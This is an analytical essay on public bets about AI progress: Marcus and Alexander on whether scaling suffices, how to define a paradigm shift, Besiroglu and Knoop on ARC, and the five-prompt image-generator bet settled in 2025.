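After refusing the bet, Alexander tried to identify his real disagreement with Marcus. He granted that GPT-3 reasoned badly but didn't think this showed much about larger models. By an estimate he called irresponsible, the human brain has 100 trillion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as GPT-3. Since GPT-3 could reason a bit despite being so much smaller, and better than GPT-2 could, he saw no reason to conclude that a brain-sized version would fail. The comparison doesn't show that it would succeed either, and Alexander said he was close to 50-50 on whether the brain's ability to model the world is just a deeper kind of pattern-matching.

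Marcus replied that he had never claimed to have a proof. He thought researchers had tested scaling with very generous funding, and that the failures were evidence that they should try something else. He also cited a new study with 442 authors, which found that some abilities improved with scale and others did not.

Alexander set out his own beliefs in five statements. Three are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

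| Alexander's statement | His probability | Marcus's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Before 2030 there will be a language model based on deep learning (training large neural networks) that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Basically agrees |
| 2. Before 2030 one will make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old | 66% | Finds the wording too vague |
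| 3. The first system most people accept as AGI will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Finds "descendant" too soft |
| 4. It will also involve no paradigm shift centred on adding neurosymbolic systems by hand | 66% | Accepts the bet |
| 5. It will involve no further paradigm shift at all, beyond what it needs to handle more than short texts | 40% | Accepts the bet |

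In March 2023, Marcus wrote that GPT-4 was "clearly better" than GPT-3, so he could no longer dispute the first statement. The prediction depended on his judgment, and it came true within a year.

He objected to the second because a model "based on deep learning" could be a hybrid in which deep learning was only one of a dozen mechanisms, so the phrase hardly excluded anything. He made a similar point about "descendant". If the first AGI were half language model and half CYC, a huge hand-built store of common-sense facts, Alexander's side could call it a descendant of GPT-3, and Marcus could call it a victory for symbolic AI.

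Both criticisms are fair, but Marcus never gave his own probability for the statement about embarrassing errors. That statement is the only one of the five that is directly about reasoning failures, and it has a deadline and a suggested human baseline. Marcus and Alexander could have fixed the wording by listing the kinds of system that wouldn't count, but they moved on to paradigm shifts instead.

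There Marcus gave a 90% probability that AI needs a paradigm shift and an 80% probability that it will need symbol manipulation. He gave a probability of less than 20% that scaling and the existing kinds of neural network could by themselves produce both AGI and reliable reasoning. He compared his 80% with the 34% that Alexander's 66% seemed to leave for neurosymbolic systems.

The comparison isn't quite right, because each of Alexander's last three statements includes the one before it. Subtracting them gives his full view of the first AGI:

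- 10% that it does not descend from deep learning in any important way
- 24% that it does, with a neurosymbolic shift
- 26% that it does, with only some other kind of shift
- 40% that it does, with no further shift

The 34% that Marcus quotes is the sum of the first two percentages. Alexander's probability for a neurosymbolic shift could be as low as 24%, so he and Marcus probably disagreed more than Marcus thought.

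Their estimates were far enough apart for a bet. Alexander put the chance of an AGI without any further shift at 40%, and Marcus's figures imply about 10%. At odds implying a 25% probability, Alexander would stake $25 against $75 from Marcus. Each would gain $15 on average by his own estimate (for Alexander, 40% of $75 minus 60% of $25; for Marcus, 90% of $25 minus 10% of $75).

But neither post names a stake or a judge, and the two men don't appear to have agreed on them later. The statements that Marcus accepted also have no deadline, so nobody wins if nobody builds an AGI. In the same post, Marcus mentions a more definite bet he had offered Elon Musk, of $100,000 that there would be no AGI by 2029. He had heard nothing back.

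Alexander's numbers are also about what the first AGI will contain, while Marcus's are about what AI needs. If engineers added a symbolic memory to a system because it was cheap and convenient, Alexander could lose the bet on neurosymbolic systems even though a larger model would have managed without one. Deciding what would count as a shift is also hard, and a reader immediately asked Marcus whether a recent language model with an external memory already qualified.

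### What would a GPT-10 still fail?

Aaronson had asked Marcus for examples of tasks that GPT-3 did badly and that Marcus predicted a GPT-10 would also do badly if nobody added new ideas. This is a much better test than the GPT-4 offer, because it requires a critic to predict which failures will last. Alexander's view implies that most such predictions will turn out wrong.

Marcus repeated an answer he had given someone else in May. He said he would post a YouTube video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels and watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' conflicts and motives, and say when to laugh.

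Marcus deserves credit for naming a result that would change his mind, but his test has serious problems. GPT-3 only took text, so a version that watched films would be more than a bigger GPT-3, and Marcus had ruled out extra "bells and whistles". Alexander's fifth statement avoids this problem by explicitly allowing sensors and longer inputs. If the developers did add new ideas, Marcus's promise would not apply, however well the model understood films. The test is also very demanding. A model might miss half the jokes in a comedy and still never lose count of trophies, so failing the test would not settle whether the simple errors that began the argument persist.

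In *gpt 4 solves gary marcus induced flubs*, the reader who put Alexander's fifteen old questions to GPT-4 asked for something closer to the original dispute. The reader wanted Marcus to publish new prompts that made GPT-4 look stupid and would mostly still work on GPT-5. One commenter added that if some class of problems will stay hard, it should be possible to build a benchmark on which models keep struggling. Such a list, with a date and a predicted failure rate, would have been easy to turn into a bet.

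### Aaronson and Pinker

Steven Pinker objected to treating the critics' questions as bets. He and Aaronson had been arguing by email with Marcus, Davis, Alexander and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. On 27 June, the two published an exchange on Aaronson's blog, titled *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022).

Pinker separates the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether scaling is the way to better AI. On the scientific question, he sees the questions from Marcus and Davis as probes of a hypothesis rather than "long bets that they have to rest their case on", and he thinks scientists should keep inventing sharper ones as they learn more. He also cites evidence beyond the errors. GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, which he equates to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children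 get pretty good at language after three years.

This is a good defence of Marcus and Davis as scientists, but it helps them much less with the engineering question. A prediction about what scaling can't do has to rule out some result, and someone who can always write a harder question after a model answers the last one can never be shown to be wrong. Pinker did say what he expected. He doubted that every larger model would avoid its predecessor's blunders, but he allowed that it might.

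Most of the exchange was about whether "general intelligence" means anything. Pinker defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many kinds as there are goals and environments. Aaronson had no definition, but argued that a computer simulating Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original would plainly count as superintelligent, so whether anyone can build one is an engineering question.

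Pinker replied that Einstein's genius did not extend to world affairs. He added that a thousandfold speed-up hardly helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, and that thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster. In the comments, Aaronson responded to the point about the number of theories. He said the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding short cuts through them, and the extra speed would come on top of that. He seems right, but experiments would still cause delays.

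Aaronson also remarked that Marcus and Alexander had offered concrete bets about what would be possible by 2030, and that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric did. The first remark is too generous, because the two bets Marcus accepted have no date. The second is partly true, since neither man claimed to be certain. But Alexander gave a 66% chance that there would be no neurosymbolic shift, which is odds of about 2 to 1 in favour, while Marcus gave it 20%, which is 4 to 1 against. Those odds differ by a factor of nearly eight, which is more than enough for a bet.

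## If later models succeed, was it scaling that did it?

Marcus bet that AI will need a "paradigm shift" when he accepted Alexander's fourth and fifth statements. Neither man defined the phrase well enough for a judge to apply it. Developers have since changed language models in at least six ways besides making them larger, and each side can claim most of those changes as its own success.

### What was the paradigm in 2022?

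The best attempt at a definition came from Antoni Valerio Miceli-Barone, a language-processing researcher at Edinburgh who had asked the field on Twitter for tangible, falsifiable predictions. Marcus replied with some undated predictions about architecture. When Miceli-Barone pressed him, Marcus asked him to define his terms, and Miceli-Barone gave a short description of the current regime. Marcus then proposed counting anything outside the first sentence of that description as a paradigm shift.

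This is a sensible way to set up a bet, because the judge needs only a list of existing methods. Marcus's list was "scaling and CNNs + RNNs + Transformers". The last three are neural network designs: convolutional networks, used mostly for images; recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time; and transformers, the design behind GPT-3. But the list leaves out training. Engineers can train the same transformer to predict text, please human raters or solve equations, and a judge would have to decide without guidance whether a new kind of training counts as a shift.

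Marcus was clearer about what he hoped to see. In 2022 he mentioned MRKL, an AI21 system in which a language model passes some questions to tools such as a calculator, and called it explicitly neurosymbolic. He was applying the same standard when he later described models with a code interpreter as neurosymbolic.

Alexander's fourth statement in Astral Codex Ten rules out a shift "centering around deliberate human addition" of the systems Marcus favours. Engineers did deliberately connect language models to code interpreters, but whether the shift centres on the interpreter depends on how much of the improvement it explains. A judge would first have to work out how much each part of a system contributed to the result.

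In the fifth statement, Alexander predicted that the "brain" of the first AGI won't differ from the AIs of 2022 much more than those differed from the AIs of 2015. Most neural language models in 2015 were recurrent networks, and researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, so his prediction would still hold after another change as big as the transformer. The word "brain" also suggests that he meant the network and not the software around it. If so, none of the six changes clearly counts against him.

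### Six changes since GPT-3

OpenAI was already training versions of GPT-3 on human feedback before Alexander and Marcus began arguing. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Gwern argued that predicting text would be enough, so learning from human preferences departs from his argument, even if it could be considered a refinement of a scaled model. It could be considered one because the architecture stays the same and the main effect may be that the model treats a prompt as a request.

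Marcus called the newer model in the 2022 retest InstructGPT, OpenAI's name for versions of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. The largest InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters, the same as the original GPT-3, so the rise from 31% to 50% on Davis and Marcus's list, at similar settings, probably had little to do with size.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning starts with problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out many attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Developers call the results reasoning models. This looks a lot like scaling, because nobody writes down rules of inference and performance improves as developers add computation. But the model now learns from whether its answer was right, and engineers have to build the problems and the checkers. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story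 in AI right now*, suggested that companies kept demonstrating such models on maths and coding because they can generate huge amounts of verified data in those fields. He doubted that the method would work as well on open-ended problems.

Reasoning models also compute for longer when they answer. A transformer does roughly the same amount of work for each token, so writing 1,000 tokens before a one-token answer takes about 1,000 times as much computation as answering immediately. Marcus himself calls this "a new thing to try to scale", and it counts as scaling in Jack Clark's broader sense, but not in the 2020 sense, which was about training.

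With code execution, the model writes a program, the surrounding software runs it, and the output goes back into the text the model is reading. If asked to count the cookies on four plates with one cookie each, the model could write a line of Python that multiplies four by one. The interpreter multiplies exactly, regardless of what the network learned in training, and that is a good reason to call code execution a new method. But Python was also available in 2019, and GPT-2 wrote code too badly to get much use out of it, so the network had to improve before the tool could help.

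Both sides claim search as their own, meaning a procedure that produces many candidate answers, checks or compares them, and keeps the best. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has long argued that search and learning are the two general methods that benefit most from extra computation. Marcus considers search to be borrowed from classical symbolic AI.

An external memory lets a model save notes and look them up later. Alexander's fifth statement allows longer inputs, and fetching an old note is a way to choose what goes into the input. But Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at nearly 100%, partly because GPT-3 had no external memory. He would presumably count adding one as a paradigm shift. A text file of notes also partly provides the store of symbolic propositions that Marcus wanted.

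The answers depend heavily on which definition a judge adopts.

| Change | More than a bigger GPT-3? | Outside Marcus's list of networks? | A symbolic system added by hand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Yes | No | Only during training, if a program marks the answers |
| Longer computation | Arguable, since GPT-3 could also write out steps | No | No |
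| Code execution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search | Yes | Yes | If a program checks the candidates |
| External memory | Yes | Unless the memory is part of the network | If it stores propositions |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning may be the most important of the six cases, and it is the hardest to classify. It is new by the first definition, old by the second and debatable by the third.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

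By February 2025 Marcus was writing that "pure scaling has not worked", by which he meant that about half a trillion dollars of investment had not produced AGI. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, had taken the opposite view in May 2022, declaring "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", though he counted making models safer and more efficient as part of the work. Marcus has since complained that people misremember his 2022 essay *Deep learning is hitting a wall*, which he now summarises as arguing that purely scaling language models would not lead to AGI. Belle and Marcus argue against "scaling is all you need" in an academic paper, *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

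Marcus's evidence in 2025 included Grok 3, which Elon Musk said used 15 times the computation of Grok 2. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that it sometimes made mistakes in basic maths and spelling, and in Marcus's own tests it invented an earthquake in Montana. These errors show that Grok 3 was unreliable, but we can't tell how much the extra computation helped without a count of Grok 2's errors on the same questions. Later that year, in *How to Rethink A.I.* in The New York Times, Marcus wrote that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better.

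It is worth asking what a hundredfold increase should achieve. By the 2020 formula that Gwern used, it multiplies the prediction error by

$$100^{-0.048} \approx 0.80$$

That is a cut of about 20%. The formula is old and covers only text prediction, not reinforcement learning, so it is a rough guide at best. But a moderate improvement is compatible with the trend continuing. Grok 4 does support Marcus's complaint that each further improvement takes far more resources than the last.

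He also argues that symbolic tools deserve the credit for much of the progress since. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) describes GPT-2 as a pure language model and says that OpenAI's o3 isn't one when it calls a Python interpreter. He quotes François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles discussed below, saying that a language model combined with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic. He also points to a graph from the launch of Grok 4 that shows its scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. By his reading, the scores without tools flattened as training increased. The scores were much higher when the model used tools.

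The graph is good evidence that tools help Grok 4 on that exam. It is weaker evidence of diminishing returns, since Marcus concedes that the units on the horizontal axis aren't clear. He thinks combining language models with tools is necessary but not sufficient. In his view, the combination still leaves reasoning unreliable and may give the language model too central a role.

Marcus went further in 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he singles out a 3,167-line piece of the program that is largely an IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concludes that "The paradigm has changed" and that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

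A long conditional in Claude Code shows that ordinary software surrounds the model, but not how much that software contributes to the agent's success. One commenter under the essay recalled that OpenAI had used simple string matching to check GPT-3's output for objectionable content. If hand-written conditions around a network are enough to make a system neurosymbolic, then GPT-3 was neurosymbolic too, and its failures were never evidence against pure networks. Marcus could reasonably reply that a filter does none of the reasoning, but he would then have to show that Claude Code's conditionals do some of it.

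In a post on X, Marcus also called Anthropic's Mythos model "probably neurosymbolic". He may be right, but the model's design is undisclosed, so his guess can't serve as evidence for the theory behind it. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he reports that a hybrid system used nearly a hundred times less energy than its neural rival, but cautions that the system was purpose-built and that the approach is "just a starting point".

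### The case for the networks

Sutton disagrees with almost all of this. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computation eventually beat knowledge that people build in by hand. He still holds this view, and Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element "is probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees with Marcus that scale alone won't be enough, but has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. If LeCun is right, Marcus would win his bet on Alexander's fifth statement but could lose the one on the fourth.

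For simple reasoning, the best evidence for Sutton's side comes from Davis, who is not an enthusiast. On his low-calculation science problems, o1-preview did much better than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had the plug-ins and OpenAI had released o1-preview without such tools. Symbolic tools at answer time therefore can't explain any of the gain. But the gain doesn't clearly support the scaling hypothesis, because o1-preview's distinguishing feature was its training to write out long reasoning.

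Running a program to get exact results should help a great deal with the laborious calculations that GPT-4 mostly failed. It adds little to problems that need almost no calculation, such as the one about trophies on a table. Marcus's claim is therefore most plausible for the laborious calculations and least plausible for problems like the trophy one.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the missing GPT-10

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered GPT with about 100 times more computation than the last, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In 2025, GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, the model before it, but outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding.

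Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains this by distinguishing pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, from post-training, which is everything developers do to it afterwards. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Then the methods behind reasoning models made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a company could get the same performance by spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the older kind of post-training, or $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new kind.

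If GPT-5 was not a scaled-up GPT-4.5, its successes and faults are both poor evidence about scaling. This applies to the reactions from disappointed users that Marcus collected in August 2025, including one from a user who had heard people call the launch "Gary Marcus Day".

GPT-4.5 is a better test, because it used about 10 times the pre-training computation of GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated from other models how much such an increase should improve benchmark scores, and found GPT-4.5 on trend or slightly above it. The model was still a disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Scaling seems to have delivered the expected improvement, but a competitor apparently found a way to get more from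 a smaller model.

In *GPT-5*, Wildeford describes the 2023 approach as taking a model and making it bigger, and says the paradigm is different now. He reached that view without using Marcus's argument about symbols. A judge who went by how people use the word "paradigm" would probably rule that it had shifted, but one who used Alexander's comparison with 2015 could easily rule that it had not.

Even the amount of training computation is hard to determine. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5. A large model can also generate training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the computation used to train the larger one.

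All this is bad news for the promise Marcus made about a GPT-10 that is "just like GPT-3" but bigger. From GPT-3 to GPT-10 there are seven generations. At the old rate, GPT-10 would need

$$100^7 = 10^{14}$$

times as much training computation as GPT-3. Transformer puts an on-trend GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ arithmetical operations for pre-training alone, which would make GPT-10 a run of about 10³⁷, or ten billion times more. OpenAI did not build even the on-trend GPT-5.

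Even if computers became cheaper, companies would have no commercial reason to build a model that relies on scaling alone, because adding reinforcement learning and tools produces a better model at any budget. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-4.5, but a larger model with all the newer training would still not be the one that Marcus described. If nobody builds that model, Marcus will never have to post his video, and his opponents won't be able to say that he was wrong. A bet on the same terms would most likely end with both sides taking their stakes back.

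### How to isolate scale

The simplest way to test the effect of size is to compare existing models of several sizes from one family. For the estimate about GPT-4.5, tmychow used eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Because the releases were so close together, tmychow assumes that Meta's methods barely improved over that period and attributes the differences between the models mainly to pre-training computation.

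The assumption isn't quite safe. Meta made the smallest models partly by cutting down larger ones and training them on the larger models' outputs, so they are probably better than models trained from scratch with the same computation. That would make the effect of scale look smaller than it is, and the trend easier for GPT-4.5 to beat. It is also uncertain whether a trend in Meta's models applies to OpenAI's.

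For reasoning failures, someone could give each model in a family the same few hundred new questions, several times each, and plot the failure rate against training computation. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the rate starts at 40% and halves with every tenfold increase. After *k* times as much computation it would be

$$f = 40\% \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\log_{10} k}$$

Reducing the failure rate to 1% would then take about 200,000 times as much computation. Alexander and Marcus could both claim the result proved them right, Alexander because scaling works and Marcus because nobody can afford it. They should therefore agree on a failure rate and a budget before they see the results.

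A developer or an outside tester can also run the same model with and without its harness, the software that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and retries. The Grok 4 graph shows roughly this kind of test. Testing both an older and a newer model this way gives four scores, which might look like these invented ones.

| | Tools off | Tools on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 50% | 60% |
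| Newer model | 75% | 90% |

The total gain is 40 points. The newer model adds 25 points without tools and 30 with them, while the tools add 10 points to the older model and 15 to the newer one. Crediting the model with 25 points and the tools with 10 leaves out 5 points, while crediting them with 30 and 15 counts those 5 twice. Those 5 points exist only because the newer model makes better use of the tools, so no calculation can assign them to the model or the tools alone. Marcus's claim about Claude Code needs at least this test, with an older Claude model in the full program and a newer one in a minimal version of it.

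But a reasoning model that learned from thousands of program-checked answers keeps what it learned when its tools are turned off. To separate the effects of model size and training method, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

Commercial releases rarely separate the effect of size from that of training, but they sometimes come close enough to be informative. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* found that a small reasoning model, Grok 3 mini on its low setting, did modestly better on ARC-AGI-1 than much larger models without reasoning training. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Size can't explain the smaller model's better score, though it could still matter a great deal among models with the same training.

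### Besiroglu against Knoop

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, and Mike Knoop, who runs the ARC Prize with Chollet, have bet on the attribution question. Besiroglu took the side of deep learning, while Knoop favours program synthesis. In early 2025 a forecasting page, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, listed a related question on whether Besiroglu would beat Knoop, with his chance of winning at 87%. The bet's terms, stake and deadline are hard to find, as is any announcement of a winner.

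Program synthesis means searching for a program that does what you want. For an ARC puzzle, a system could generate thousands of short programs, run each on the example grids, keep one that produces the right outputs, and run it on the new grid. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued that deep learning was not enough to win their prize and had to be combined with this kind of search. If the winning system combines the two, both bettors can claim to have won the bet.

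One ARC entry shows why it is hard to attribute success to scaling. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes a neural network that scored 58% on ARC's private test set, the best result at the time. Its developers used two additional techniques. The first alters each puzzle, for example by rotating the grids, has the network solve every version, reverses the alterations and takes a vote among the answers. This raised accuracy by up to 260%, to as much as 3.6 times the original score. The second trains the network further at test time, before it answers, and raised accuracy by up to another 300%.

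The paper credits deep learning, and Besiroglu could too, since the network predicts the answer grid directly. Knoop could still argue that the network did much worse until people designed a procedure around it, though his case would have been stronger if the system had written programs.

The two sides disagree about what kind of system o1 is. ARC Prize counted o1 and AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system, as going beyond pure deep learning by using program search. Someone like Sutton could just as well call o1 a neural network with more training. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a LessWrong post, proposes that ordinary training already does something like program synthesis inside the network. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, Besiroglu and Knoop have bet on two descriptions of the same process.

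Bettors could avoid arguing about whether scaling caused a later model's success by betting on something a judge can observe, such as whether the first system to pass a given score wrote and ran a program while answering. With the source code, a judge could check that in an afternoon. For a closed commercial model, the judge would have to take the company's word for it.

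## Why did a bet on five pictures take three years to settle?

Besiroglu and Knoop need a judge who can decide what kind of system won. In June 2022, Alexander and a reader who writes as Vitor bet on something much easier to observe: whether an image generator could draw five odd scenes. Alexander won in 2025. The bet took three years mainly because they had set the test for 1 June 2025. Alexander claimed victory after three months but withdrew the claim when other people disagreed with him about what was in the pictures.

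### The terms

Alexander had been trying to design stained glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's newest image generator. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half human and half raven. DALL-E 2 could draw each thing in a description, but it often mixed up which details belonged to which. It lacked compositionality, the ability to work out what a description means from its parts and how they fit together. Surge AI compared DALL-E 2 to a "bag-of-words model", which ignores word order and so can't tell a horse riding an astronaut from an astronaut riding a horse.

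Alexander expected these problems to go away after a few months of research. Vitor thought they came from the lack of "an actual internal world model", as Alexander quotes him in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. He called a true solution AI-complete, meaning about as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet. They agreed on five prompts:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth
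2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
3. Digital art: a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, they would give each prompt to the best image generator they could access, chosen by Alexander, and collect ten images. A prompt would pass if at least one image was "correct in every particular". Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts passed. If the two disagreed, Gwern would judge.

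The loser would pay $100, so the implied probability was 50% for each side. Surge AI gives the stake as $3,000 but cites no source. Alexander quotes $100 from the original terms and asked Vitor for that amount at the end, so the larger figure is almost certainly a mistake. Surge AI also gives the deadline as "by June 1, 2025", while the original terms had "on". Surge AI's wording would have allowed a model to win the bet at any time before the deadline, but under the original terms only a test on the day counted, unless Vitor agreed to settle early.

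### Ten tries at each picture

The rule that one good image in ten is enough helped Alexander a great deal. Suppose a generator has a probability *q* of drawing a scene correctly in any one image. Its chance of passing a prompt is then

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^{10}$$

If *q* is 10%, *P* is about 65%. If the five prompts are equally hard and independent of one another, the chance of passing at least three is

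$$10P^3(1-P)^2 + 5P^4(1-P) + P^5 \approx 77\%$$

So Alexander would probably have won with a generator that got nine images out of ten wrong. With one image per prompt, the same generator would have passed three prompts less than 1% of the time.

| Chance that one image is correct | Chance of passing a prompt | Chance of winning the bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
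| 20% | 89% | 99% |

Vitor realised soon after agreeing to the bet that counting only the best image made it too easy for Alexander to win, but he didn't try to pull out. A reader of Astral Codex Ten later pointed out that three correct images among the fifty, or 6%, could be enough.

Some prompts are harder than others for real generators, which can make the bet much harder to win than the table suggests. A model that always draws the cat correctly but always gets the other four pictures wrong has a 20% success rate overall, but it can't win.

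### The claim of victory in 2022

In September 2022, people with access to some newer image generators helped Alexander run his prompts through them. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he gave 3/5 to Google's Imagen, 2/5 to Google's Parti and 0/5 to both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Parti drew a third scene correctly in its eleventh image, but only the first ten counted. A generator that gets a scene right one time in eleven would get it right at least once in ten new images about 61% of the time, so the difference between 2/5 and 3/5 could easily be luck.

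Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He gave Imagen credit for the cat, the llama and the basketball. The robot in the basketball picture wore a little hat, which he accepted as an attempt at a farmer because he thought asking for a robot had complicated the request. He was much stricter with DALL-E 2, rejecting its picture of a farmer in front of a cathedral because the farmer was not inside.

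Many readers disagreed with his verdict, and Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, asked ten of its workers to grade the images. Nine of them approved the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the best llama, because some thought the object on its rear was a globe, not a bell, or that the robot was holding it. One objected that the robot looked more like a teenager than a child. Nobody saw a farmer or a cathedral in the basketball pictures, and most of the balls looked orange. Surge AI concluded that only the cat had clearly passed, for a score of 1/5, and Alexander agreed to wait until 2025.

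Surge AI also showed some pictures to workers who hadn't seen the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the guesses it published for the cat picture, nobody mentioned a factory (one person suggested a talent show stage) or said the robot was looking at the cat. These guesses may be about a different picture from the one that nine workers approved. Still, people probably see a factory in a picture more easily when they know it is supposed to be there. Alexander also knew what the pictures were supposed to show, and he had a stake in the result.

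A second dispute was about whether replacing people with robots made some prompts easier, as readers of Astral Codex Ten suspected. Men often wear top hats in pictures and robots rarely do, so removing the man might stop the generator from putting the hat on the wrong head. But one reader tried the robot version eight times in DALL-E, and the hat ended up on the robot every time. This is good evidence that the change didn't make the cat prompt easy, at least for DALL-E. The change probably made the farmer prompt harder, because people have a much clearer idea of what a farmer looks like than of what a robot farmer looks like.

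It is also unclear whether Vitor had agreed to the robots. In 2025 Alexander wrote that they had both agreed to the substitution. About a week later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, he reported Vitor's complaint that Alexander had changed the terms to deal with the models' limitations, and had claimed and then withdrawn victory, all without consulting him. Alexander accepted the complaint and apologised.

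Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, objected to the whole test, citing the ten tries, the tiny number of prompts and the decision to report the best result from several models. The last complaint is serious. If four generators each had a 5% chance of drawing any scene correctly on each try, each would have a 32% chance of winning, but the chance that at least one would win would be about 79%.

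Marcus's comparison with coin tosses is less convincing. He notes that five heads in a row will happen by luck once in 32 attempts, but a generator that ignored the prompt entirely would hardly ever draw a cat in a top hat. A few correct pictures are therefore evidence that a generator sometimes combines details correctly.

Marcus preferred Winoground, a benchmark of 1,600 items that tests whether models can match pairs of pictures to captions containing the same words in a different order. People scored about 90%, and none of the models its makers tested did much better than chance. Winoground is much larger than the five-picture bet and has a human baseline, but it doesn't test whether models can draw pictures from descriptions, which is what Alexander and Vitor had bet on.

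### From DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT 4o

Explaining the bet in Astral Codex Ten in 2022, Alexander predicted that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and could solve all of these problems. OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in that period, but it couldn't solve them all. Chen (2024) gave it 2 out of 5 in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, which outraged prediction-market users who had put Alexander's chance of winning that year at 62%.

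Chen had collected ten images per prompt and asked five workers to rate each one. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images and the farmer right in two, but none of its images for the other three prompts passed. That is 11 correct images out of 50, or 22%. A generator with a 22% success rate on every prompt would meet the bet's terms more than 99% of the time. DALL-E 3 fell short because nine of its 11 correct images were for the cat prompt. All 50 images from Midjourney, a rival generator, failed.

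DALL-E 3 came closest on the astronaut prompt. In one image the fox wore red lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox with both hands, but people who described the picture without knowing the prompt saw a cherry or a tongue at the fox's mouth, not lipstick. DALL-E 3 drew both details, but never in the same picture, which is the problem Vitor had in mind. Ten failures don't prove that it never could, since a generator that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

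By December 2024, Google's Imagen 3 had probably reached the pass mark. One person who tried the prompts counted four passes, even though the generator returned at most four images per prompt. Alexander graded a December set, apparently the same one, and counted three. They disagreed about whether the fox was wearing lipstick. Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run until its end date.

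A reader generated the final images with ChatGPT 4o on 1 June 2025. Alexander counted five passes out of five and said each picture came out right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Vitor conceded.

| Prompt | Imagen, by Alexander (2022) | Imagen, by Surge AI (2022) | DALL-E 3, by Surge AI (2024) | Imagen 3, by Alexander (2024) | ChatGPT 4o, by Alexander (2025) |
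| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raven | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Cat | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Llama | Pass | Split | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Fox | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Farmer | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Total | 3/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |

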